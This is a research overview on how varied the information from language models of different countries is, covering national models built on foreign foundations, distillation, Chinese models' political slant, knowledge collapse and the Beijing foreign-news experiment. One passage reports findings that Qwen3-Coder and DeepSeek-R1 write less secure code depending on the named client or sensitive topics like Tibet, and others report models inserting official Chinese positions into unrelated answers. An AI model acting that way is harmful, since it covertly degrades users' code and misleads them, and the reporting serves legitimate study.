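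A sample of fixed size can catch nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer but miss many of a varied model's rare claims. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, the share of a system's output that its sampled claims represent. For large samples, the estimate is close to

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

where n is the number of claims and f₁ is the number that appear only once. If 100 of 1,000 claims appear only once, coverage is about 90%, and roughly one in ten further claims would be new. The team then trimmed the samples until every system had the same coverage.

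Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest average of any system, at 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 Google results scored 3,110, or 18.7% more, and this is a minimum because coverage of the web pages was often too low for a full comparison. Few people would read all those pages or question GPT-5 in 200 ways, but someone who did the first could meet a wider range of claims than someone who did the second.

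Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models repeat the same claims because they memorise more. Retrieval raised diversity by about 70% on average, and by more for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about other countries. This is probably because the searches ran from the United States and returned more varied pages on some countries than on others.

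The rise in diversity may be compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models repeat themselves more, because Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording and the task. A newer model could give nearly the same answer every time to one prompt and still vary its answers more across different prompts. Some of the rise might also come from the clustering, which missed about 14% of matches in a check. If newer models phrase the same fact in more ways, the program would count some of those phrasings as new claims.

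Each score measures how varied one system's claims are, so the study doesn't show how many new claims a GPT-5 user would gain by also using Qwen. Qwen's lack of improvement doesn't answer that question either, because a model that makes fewer claims could still make some that GPT-5 doesn't.

### English knowledge and local knowledge

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in a local language. For five countries, the claims reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and for the other three there was no significant difference. The prompts were in English, which favours English sources, but many foreigners also ask about these countries in English.

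The language of a question can change which facts a model gives. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 Chinese, American and French models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov as a possible inventor of radio 85% of the time in Russian, but only about half the time in other languages. They named China's Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often when asked in Chinese. They named Marconi, Bell and Newton almost every time in every language.

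Fewer than 5% of the answers presented one inventor as the only candidate, so readers usually learned that there was a dispute. When answers in English left something out, it was often the less famous rival's name. A reader could easily find Popov by asking the same model in Russian, without consulting a Russian model.

### Several models, the same mistake

People may also consult a second model to check the first. This works best when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Having the same developer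 raised the agreement by only about two percentage points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would fool people too. Either way, agreement among several models isn't independent confirmation that an answer is right.

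### What the developer's country adds

Few of these studies separate the effect of a developer's country from other differences between models. Tests of everyday values come closer to doing so. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys on moral questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese. On one survey, the Chinese models leaned towards the American respondents about a tenth less than the American models did. On the other, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made its answers only slightly more like those of the Chinese respondents.

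*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models could imitate survey respondents from several countries. No model was best at imitating respondents from its own country or the closest available substitute. Of all the nationalities tested, China's Qwen imitated Chinese respondents worst and Slovaks best.

Chinese and American models can differ for reasons other than culture. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), Baidu's Ernie rated intense positive feelings such as excitement as more desirable than GPT-4o did, the reverse of what psychologists have usually found when comparing Chinese people with Americans. The paper compared only one model from each country, so the difference could just as well come from the companies. Sharing training data, being built from the same earlier model, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs)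 could make models from different countries more alike.

On questions that no government cares about, consulting a second model adds modest variety, and choosing one from a different country seems to add little more. The clearest exception is knowledge of the developer's own culture. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, asked six Chinese and four American models 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture, with web search switched off. The Chinese models' average accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions, 11 points higher on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16 points higher on short-answer questions. For example, when GPT-5.1 was asked to recite three poems about the winter solstice, two of the poems it gave were not about the solstice.

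The quiz was already on GitHub, so some models may have seen the answers in training. Web search would probably narrow the gap. The advantage also depends on which Chinese model a person picks. All four American models got a question about the four great tragedies of Yuan dynasty drama wrong, as did Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin.

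## National models built on foreign models

Governments often pay for national models because they want a model that knows the local culture, but few pay for the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers of national models usually take a foundation, a model that a foreign company has released, and train it further on local text. They can continue its pre-training, so that it keeps learning to predict the next word but from text in the local languages, or they can give it new post-training. Both methods adjust the foundation's existing weights, so a national model may keep much of what its foundation learned, including its slants.

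*Speaking in Code* (Noor and Kanitroj, 2025) counted 35 language models made for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Until 2022, every one was built on an American model. In 2023, some developers turned to France's Mistral or to local models. In 2024, five of the region's 21 new models were built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, Noor wrote in the *Taipei Times*. Qwen has become popular elsewhere too. In the first half of 2025, it was the foundation of 39% of the retrained models on Hugging Face, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*.

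### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, the national programme that develops the SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages, trained the first version from scratch on about a trillion tokens. The team did this partly because it wanted to avoid copyrighted text and couldn't have checked what a foreign model had been trained on. Noor and Kanitroj report that 64% of the training text was in English and only 13% in Southeast Asian languages, though that was still far more than the share in Meta's Llama 2, which was under 0.5%.

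In 2024 the team switched to continuing the pre-training of good open models. AI Singapore explained in its notes on version 2 that this "might be more sustainable over the longer run". The choice is understandable given the budget, since SEA-LION shares a S$70 million programme with a second national model (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*).

| Version | Released | Foundations | Foundation's country |
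|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | none | – |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | US |
| 3 | from November 2024 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | US |
| 4 | from 2025 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Apertus | US, China, Switzerland |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | China, US |
| 5 | November 2026 | Qwen, Nemotron, Gemma | China, US |

The last row comes from a catalogue of models, LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*.

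AI Singapore released version 4 of its model in two forms, one built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on a Google DeepMind model. It later released another version built on Switzerland's Apertus. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* and Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* each correctly present their own company's model as a foundation of version 4. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) makes version 4 sound like a switch from an American supplier to a Chinese one. Working with several foundation models makes a national programme less dependent on any one supplier.

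The amount of local training also varies. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, then added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about 0.3% as much, for the Singapore version. That percentage probably understates the effect of the new text, because the model learned from it last.

AI Singapore did no further pre-training for version 4.5. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, its technical description of the larger of the two models, lists only distillation, which trains a model to imitate another (the teacher), and model merging, which combines the weights of several trained versions. The teacher was a much bigger Qwen model, so Alibaba supplied both the base model and the teacher.

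AI Singapore tested this model on translation, summarising, reasoning, toxicity and cultural knowledge, among other things. An American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judged its conversations. The Qwen-based version 4 ranked first among open models of its size class on the regional benchmark, which is good evidence that it handles Southeast Asian languages well. None of the listed tests measures political slant, so the results don't show whose account of the South China Sea dispute the model gives.

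### Indonesia and Taiwan

The makers of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI call it "a testament to Indonesia's commitment to AI sovereignty", but it builds on models from Singapore and the United States. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes Sahabat-AI as one of the models that build on Singapore's SEA-LION, whose version 3 builds on Google's Gemma 2. Although the three models come from different countries, someone who compared them might get much the same answer from each on any subject that the later training barely covered.

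Adapting a foreign model can take little computing, as a newer Indonesian model shows. In October 2026 GoTo, the company behind the ride-hailing app Gojek, released a 27-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 3. Yeo (2026) reports in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* that GoTo continued the pre-training for five days on 64 chips, then spent three days training the model on instructions. It used about 65 billion tokens, mostly in Indonesian, with 10 billion in Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak. In GoTo's tests, the model beat similarly sized open models in all four regional languages. It also beat GoTo's own earlier model, which was more than twice as large.

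GoTo gathered some of this text with universities, government agencies and media organisations, and one university collected present-day Batak for the project. Foreign developers may have little of that material, so Batak speakers could gain both a usable chatbot and facts that other models lack. But eight days of training probably did not change most of what Gemma had already learned about topics such as the Cold War.

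Taiwan developed TAIDE partly for a political purpose, to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots. According to Chavez, the project cost $7.4 million, and its developers retrained Llama 2 and later Llama 3 on text from Taiwanese government bodies and media. Building on an American model was consistent with the project's political purpose.

This kind of retraining may be able to change a model's political answers. Waight and colleagues also used Llama 2, and retraining it on scripted news moved its answers in Beijing's favour. Taiwanese text could plausibly have a comparable effect in the other direction, but the experiment tested Chinese government text, so it can't show how far TAIDE moved.

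### Training from scratch

A few countries have trained their own models instead of adapting foreign ones. The United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon models from scratch, but mainly on English-language sources, so they learned largely from the same kind of text as Meta's and Google's models. An Indonesian model built on an American one and trained further on 50 billion tokens of local text may well give a more distinctive account of Indonesia than Falcon gives of the Emirates.

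Two smaller projects in Southeast Asia rely less on foreign text. The Vietnamese model PhoGPT was trained on 102 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and the Malaysian MaLLaM family on 90 billion tokens of Malaysian material. MaLLaM's developers chose this material to reduce "English-centric biases". The models in both projects have at most 5 billion parameters, so they can store far less information than the large foreign models. Their answers may be more local but less reliable.

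Japan's Fugaku-LLM project, by contrast, aimed to avoid dependence on foreign technology. Its developers trained the model from scratch on a Japanese supercomputer with Fujitsu processors. That protects Japan if a foreign supplier withdraws its model, but it doesn't by itself make the answers different from those of foreign models.

Swiss institutions trained Apertus from scratch, and developers in other countries can build on it. AI Singapore reports in *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* that it trained Apertus further on about 6.4 million examples of instructions and answers for Southeast Asia. When a country publishes its own base model, developers of later national models have one more model to build on.

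### Distillation between countries

A model can also inherit from a foreign model without using its weights, through distillation. In the kind that AI Singapore used, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A common measure of the mismatch between them is

mismatch = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose a teacher continues "Taiwan is a" with "province" 90% of the time and "country" 10% of the time, while the student gives each word 50%. The mismatch is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Training reduces it towards zero, and the student comes to share the teacher's preference. But this happens directly only for the kinds of questions in the training set. A student that copies a teacher's answers about flats and recipes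 may learn little of its politics.

This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so a company that wants to distil a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT usually has to collect its written answers and train on those. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, 2026).

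Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use it, including Singapore's, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and they disagreed about what made the models more capable, not about whether the models give readers the same information.

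Hetzscholdt's *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION variant* (2026), an overview that Claude wrote, concludes that distillation can pass on style, framing and some values, but that Chinese models did not simply inherit the biases of American ones. The overview isn't a neutral source, because Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies with an interest in the dispute.

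In comparisons of their answers, Chinese models resemble American ones on everyday questions and values. This could be because they learned from American models' answers, or because both learned from the same English-language web. But on almost every prompt about Chinese politics that Waight and colleagues tried, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to Beijing than GPT-4o. If DeepSeek did learn from American models, either it didn't pick up their portrayal of China or later training removed it.

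Distillation can make a national model's origins hard to trace. If the accusation against Alibaba is correct, some of what SEA-LION learned from Qwen may have originally come from an American model.

### What a Chinese foundation passes on

Hetzscholdt claims in a subtitle that projects such as SEA-LION "import a Chinese state layer by default". The best direct evidence is more mixed. Ozerov found in the Vals AI tests that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards official Chinese positions than the originals and endorse those positions less often, but that "the original model's lean can still creep out".

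Older tests suggest how that could happen. Willison (2024) describes a developer who asked Qwen 2 for the political status of Taiwan and got the reply that it "has never been a country". When the developer wrote "Tell me about Taiwan" instead, the model replied that the island had governed itself since 1949. Qwen 2 had evidently learned both accounts, and the wording of the request determined which one appeared. Retraining might therefore change the answer to the obvious question, while a less obvious one could still produce the official account. The developer found little or no censorship in some retrained versions called Dolphin, but the test was informal and may have missed such cases.

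CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, has gathered broader evidence of what Chinese models might pass on to models built on them. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and about Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights. CEIAS wanted to know whether the rules on what Chinese models say about China affect their answers about everywhere else.

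Some models apparently steer answers about other countries toward China. When CEIAS asked Kimi how Australia views the international order, the answer soon turned to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Claude scored how far each answer strayed from the country in the question. For the ten most sensitive topics, the middle columns of the table give the share of answers in which material about China displaced a substantial part of the answer. The last column covers all 40 questions about Taiwan, where the usual problem was a refusal to treat Taiwan as a country.

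| Model | Sensitive topics, English | Sensitive topics, Mandarin | Questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

The four models' average rate on sensitive topics rises from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. The question's topic mattered much more than the country it asked about. Words such as "opposition" or "censorship" made a difference, but whether the government was friendly or hostile to Beijing did not. CEIAS suspects the cause is China's approval process, in which a company must show that its model handles at least 90% of a 2,000-question test set acceptably and keep wrongful refusals of harmless questions to 5% or less. A model trained to pass might learn to give a safe official answer whenever it recognises a sensitive topic, even in a question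 about Kenya.

CEIAS asked each question only once per language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service whose providers may add their own instructions. The scores measure only how much China intrudes, so an answer that is wrong about Kenya but doesn't mention China is not penalized.

Qwen's row is the most relevant to national models. On most sensitive topics, Qwen seems a fairly safe foundation, with little difference between its English and Mandarin answers, but it was the worst of the four on Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first stated that the island is an inalienable part of China. CEIAS tested the same Qwen 3.5 model that AI Singapore used as the teacher for SEA-LION 4.5. However, it tested only the Chinese originals, so its results don't show whether SEA-LION responds the same way. That depends on what was in Singapore's training questions and how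 much of the foundation model's behaviour remained.

AI Singapore's version 4 models would be a good test of whether a foreign foundation model affects a national model's answers. They are built on Gemma (American), Qwen (Chinese) and Apertus (Swiss), each with further training for the same region. If the Qwen version described Taiwan differently from the other two, the foundation would be the most likely reason, though the further training also differed.

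Models built on a foreign model can also inherit faults that no political questionnaire would find. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the company Hirundo found Qwen3-Coder writes more or less secure code depending on the client named in the instructions. Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model, so it has a reason to advertise the flaw. But CEIAS cites a similar finding by the security company CrowdStrike about another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, which was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned a sensitive subject such as Tibet.

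This influence could be widespread. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) puts the number of models derived from Qwen at more than 100,000. Most aren't national models, and many probably never receive a political question.

However, a model's political lean is not enough to show which model it was built on. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranked seventh of 25 in Ozerov's test for pro-China lean, above four of the ten Chinese models and every other non-Chinese model. Building on a Chinese model could produce that result, but so could Chinese training text, distillation or choices in post-training. Three American models, Laguna S 2.1, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 4 Argon, also ranked above at least one Chinese model. Canada's Command A Plus and Germany's Kolibri-1 ranked lower, among the leading American models.

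### Counting foundations instead of models

The effective number used earlier for claims can also show how much variety of ancestry lies behind a list of national models. Suppose that ten countries each have one. Four of the models rest on foundation A, three on B, two on C and one on D, so the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Then

D = exp(−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)) = exp(1.28) ≈ 3.6

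The ten models are as varied as a group split evenly among 3.6 foundations. If each model had its own foundation, the number would be 10. By the same measure, the number is 2.6 for the five models that LLM Reference lists under SEA-LION 5, three of which are built on Qwen.

These figures give every model equal weight, however many people use it. If the four models built on foundation A had 85% of all users in the ten countries and the other three foundations had 5% each, the effective number would fall to about 1.8.

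The count is also too pessimistic because it treats all models built on the same foundation as identical. Later training can add languages, local facts and even a different political outlook, as it did in retrained versions of Llama and Qwen. A Balinese speaker who switches from Gemma to GoTo's model gets something new, even though GoTo's model is built on Gemma.

In another respect, the count is too high, because it treats different foundation models as unrelated. Developers train these models on much of the same web text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and this overlap in training may be one reason. So the number of distinct accounts that the ten models can give could be higher or lower than 3.6. The figure is most useful as a warning against judging the variety of accounts by the number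 of countries the models come from.

### Knowledge collapse

Shared ancestry may matter more over time, because today's models write some of the text that future models will learn from. Model collapse is the decline in quality when developers repeatedly train models on models' own output. A model that has only partly learned a rare fact seldom includes it in its output. The fact therefore appears less often in the next model's training data, and after a few rounds the fact disappears. A model that learns only from its own output cannot recover it. The feared result for society is knowledge collapse, in which what people know shrinks to a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas.

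Hodel and West tested whether several different models slow this process. They trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, each on part of a text and then on the copies' pooled output. They ran the experiment with two models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, and about 800,000 tokens of real text. In each round, every copy read 128-token passages and wrote a continuation of the same length for each.

The total amount of text stayed the same, so each of 16 models had only a sixteenth of it. After each round, the researchers measured how well the models predicted a separate set of real text, using perplexity:

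perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the real text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20.

Judged by average perplexity over the rounds so far, the single model led for the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2, because it started with all the real text. The group of 16 began badly because each model had seen so little text, but it improved over later rounds. The group of four did best over ten rounds. When Hodel and West continued to 20 rounds with OPT, the best number of models rose above four, and with a larger version of OPT it was already 16 after ten rounds.

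Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text similar to what it would write itself, while another model's text may contain things the first one lost or never learned. They also suggest that dividing the text among models means each trains on less of the bad material once the quality has dropped. They checked whether the amount of text, the number of models or overfitting alone could explain the results, and none fully could. They still present their explanation as a hypothesis.

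### From the experiment to real national models

All 16 copies in the experiment began with the same weights, just as several countries' models may begin with Qwen or Gemma. They would count as one model if we counted only base models, but training on different text made them different enough to slow the collapse. This is encouraging for countries that can't afford to train a model from scratch.

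But the different text was essential. In another test, two models trained on separate parts of the text did better than two trained on the same part, and adding more similar models didn't prevent collapse. Real national models share much of their web text, so ten versions of Gemma with a little local training might behave more like one model than like ten. Different base models also helped. Pairing OPT with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either with a copy of itself.

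Hodel and West divided their text among the models at random, so each model lacked different facts and the others could supply them. Censorship, however, removes the same facts from many sources. If several models learned from the same censored pages, or were built on the same Chinese model, pooling their output wouldn't bring those facts back. None of the models in the experiment had been trained to repeat a government's false claim, either. If the pool included such a model, the others would learn the claim along with everything else. The experiment measures the benefit of variety when every model starts from honest text, which isn't true of all national models.

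Two other differences between the experiment and the real web affect the size of the benefit. Developers keep adding text written by people, which slows collapse for all models. When Hodel and West imitated this by replacing 10% of the models' output with real text in each round, it helped the single model most, but the best number of models barely changed. Every model in the experiment also contributed equally to the pool, while on the real web a few popular chatbots probably write far more than all the national models together.

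The balance may differ between languages. English has many models and a huge amount of human writing. In Batak or Balinese, one or two models could soon produce a large share of the available text, so these languages may be the closest real equivalent to Hodel and West's single model. The researchers recommend public funding for systems that use less common data and serve minority communities. For languages like these, new writing by people would probably help more than another model trained on the same small body of text.

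## Who consults a source from another country

People see only the answers they look up, no matter how many countries build models. The best evidence on whether people look up foreign accounts when they can predates today's chatbots. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months and encouraged some of them to read foreign news.

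### Free access in Beijing

In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students from two universities without telling them that the study concerned internet access. Of these, 331 already used tools to bypass the government's blocks on foreign websites, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups.

| Group | Students | Free access | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | no | no |
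| Encouragement only | 328 | no | yes |
| Access only | 313 | yes | no |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | yes | yes |

The second group was included to test whether the encouragement alone, without any foreign news, changed students' answers. It made almost no difference. About three quarters of all the students completed the final survey in April 2017, and dropout rates were similar across groups.

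Price was probably not the main obstacle even before the experiment. Such tools were free or cost up to $25 a month, but only about 3% of China's internet users regularly bought one. The tool that Chen and Yang handed out was among the best on sale and took less than a minute to set up, but only 55% of the students who were given only access activated it. The rest probably hadn't just missed the message, because 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account in the same way activated it within a week.

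Almost none of the access-only students read foreign news. Even among those who used the tool actively, fewer than 5% visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. These active users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang couldn't see what students searched for or watched on those four sites, so the students may have seen some political material there. But their time on foreign sites didn't rise when sensitive news broke, which suggests they mostly came for other things.

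### What four months of encouragement changed

For the first two months of encouragement, students received newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and pointed out how differently these sites report sensitive events. The newsletters had no visible effect on what students read. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding the answer on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. During the quiz period, those who had switched on the tool read the paper for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

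The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. Counting everyone with access, including those who never used the tool, they spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than the other students. That is a small increase, but even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. Reading rose by 157% in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media didn't cover, so students were apparently looking for news they couldn't get at home.

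The newsletters had already done what Yang called for in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019): "We need to tell people where to look." They may have helped, but students started reading the newspaper only when someone paid them to try it.

In the final survey, Chen and Yang asked seven questions about recent events that Chinese media hadn't reported. Encouraged students with access got 0.9 more of them right than the control group. The two groups did equally well on events that Chinese media had covered, so the foreign news added to what the encouraged students knew without displacing domestic news. These students were also 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Hardly anyone in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.

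Their opinions changed too. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to protest.

Knowing more didn't always make students' judgments more accurate. The encouraged readers expected the Shanghai share index to end 2017 at about 3,046, while the other students' average guess of roughly 3,364 was closer to the actual 3,307. Reading an American newspaper also made students too optimistic about American growth.

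The effects were largest among students who initially knew the least, though Chen and Yang advise caution because they compared so many subgroups. If the pattern is real, it fits Pan and Xu's argument that censored chatbots do the most harm to people who know little about politics. These people have the most to gain from a foreign source, but they probably have the least reason to think of consulting one.

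### Lack of access and lack of demand

People may fail to consult a foreign source because they lack access to it. A government may block it, its owner may not offer it in their country, or it may cost too much. Others may have access but lack demand, meaning they see no reason to use the source. In Beijing, giving people access made little difference until the researchers also increased demand.

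More than 99% of the students knew about censorship, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the lack of demand. Students who didn't use the tools tended to think that foreign outlets would add little to what they had read in the Chinese press. Those who were encouraged to read foreign outlets came to think they added more, and 23% of them later paid to keep their access, compared with under 1% of the control group. The belief that foreign outlets add little is hard to correct because people who hold it don't do the reading they would need to find out what they are missing.

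Fear of the authorities seems a less likely explanation, because a payment of $2.50 was enough to overcome it. Chen and Yang can't rule out that part of the lasting effect comes from habit or the effort of a first visit.

Knowledge also spread slowly to other students. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a sensitive event if a roommate read foreign news and knew about it. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving many more students access alone wouldn't have informed the rest, but also giving every student the encouragement would have.

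The participants were elite students in two unusually eventful years, and their foreign source was a newspaper. A foreign chatbot takes less effort to use than a newspaper because it answers questions directly. But people still have to ask, and someone who uses ChatGPT only for homework may learn as little about Chinese politics from it as the students did from Google Maps.

The encouraged students also read one foreign paper and spent almost no time on any other foreign news site. Chen and Yang presume that a second paper had little to add. If chatbot users behave the same way, the first foreign model may change what they learn far more than the third or fourth.

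### Where people use foreign chatbots

In much of the world, people's usual chatbot is already foreign. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that ChatGPT was the most widely used AI system in all six countries it covered, which were Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. For a Dane who uses ChatGPT, consulting a chatbot from a second country means adding one such as DeepSeek or Mistral.

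DeepSeek is most popular where American chatbots are hard to get. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share by country for the second half of 2025.

| Country | DeepSeek's share | Main limit on American chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | the government blocks ChatGPT |
| Belarus | 56% | Western companies' own restrictions |
| Cuba | 49% | restrictions on US services |
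| Russia | 43% | sanctions and regulatory action |

Use of DeepSeek is also high in Iran, and Microsoft estimates that it is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. The chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card, and Chinese companies such as Huawei have promoted it through partnerships with African telecom firms. Its use is low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea, where other chatbots meet people's needs.

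These shares describe only people who use AI. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), AI users made up 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026. AI use is low in Belarus and Cuba, so DeepSeek has a large share of a small market there.

The estimates are also rough. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Diffusion Technical Report* that Microsoft measures AI use with anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for people's access to devices and their use of phones. If the DeepSeek shares use similar data, they probably miss what Russians ask Alice through a Yandex speaker. That might explain how DeepSeek can have 43% of the Russian market when Alice is the most popular chatbot there. The Chinese figure may also be too high, since it leaves only 11% for Baidu, Alibaba, Moonshot and everyone else.

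Even accurate market shares couldn't show how many people compare answers. A Cuban who uses DeepSeek is consulting a foreign source but may have no other chatbot to check it against. A Russian who uses DeepSeek may or may not use Alice too. High use of a foreign model can mean that people have switched sources but still rely on only one.

Australia, Germany and the United States have also sought to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft, which sells a rival chatbot, has banned its employees from using DeepSeek. But Americans can still use it at home, so its low use in the United States looks more like a result of low demand than of restrictions. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, only 20% of people had heard of DeepSeek in mid-2025, and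 more people distrusted it than trusted it. Argentina was an exception, with slightly more trust than distrust.

This lack of demand may be reasonable, because DeepSeek offers Western readers few additional facts about Chinese politics. The Beijing students, by contrast, underrated a newspaper full of news they couldn't get at home.

### Using more than one chatbot

Many people use several chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The survey found that 49% used chatbots. By product, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, so chatbot users used about 2.4 products each on average.

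That average could come from most users using two or three chatbots or from a minority using many. The survey can't show which, because Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT but only half of the sample about each of the others. All seven products are American, so the survey also doesn't measure how many people combine models from different countries.

Market research is mixed on whether people use more than one chatbot. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* describes people who rely on one main chatbot and have little reason to compare it with others. In PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 70% of people used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini. If both figures refer to the same group, at least 30% used both for that purpose, though they may have asked each one different questions. In Inflection AI's *Who's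 Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), most respondents used several chatbots, but the respondents were technology enthusiasts.

News is a small part of what people use chatbots for. In Pew's survey, 13% of adults used them to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people globally use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call chatbots their main source. Use is higher among people who already follow the news closely.

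Some of these users check what they read. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. This is one of the more common uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, so some people there apparently want a second opinion on the news. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original sources. That would be nearly half of the users, though people may exaggerate how often they click through.

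Neither Pew nor the Reuters Institute reports how many people ask two chatbots the same political question. In the 2025 survey, many people who saw AI answers in search results said they checked answers about health or politics against non-AI sources. That may be better than asking a second chatbot, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Foreign models that people don't choose

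People can also use a foreign model without looking for one. According to ClickOrlando, DeepSeek's popularity in many places coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. The default may not be the cause, since these phones may sell best where American services are scarce. But defaults seem to matter in the United States too, where PYMNTS found that 73% of AI platform users with Android phones used Google's Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones.

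More people see AI answers in search results than use standalone AI systems. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, while 34% had used a standalone AI system.

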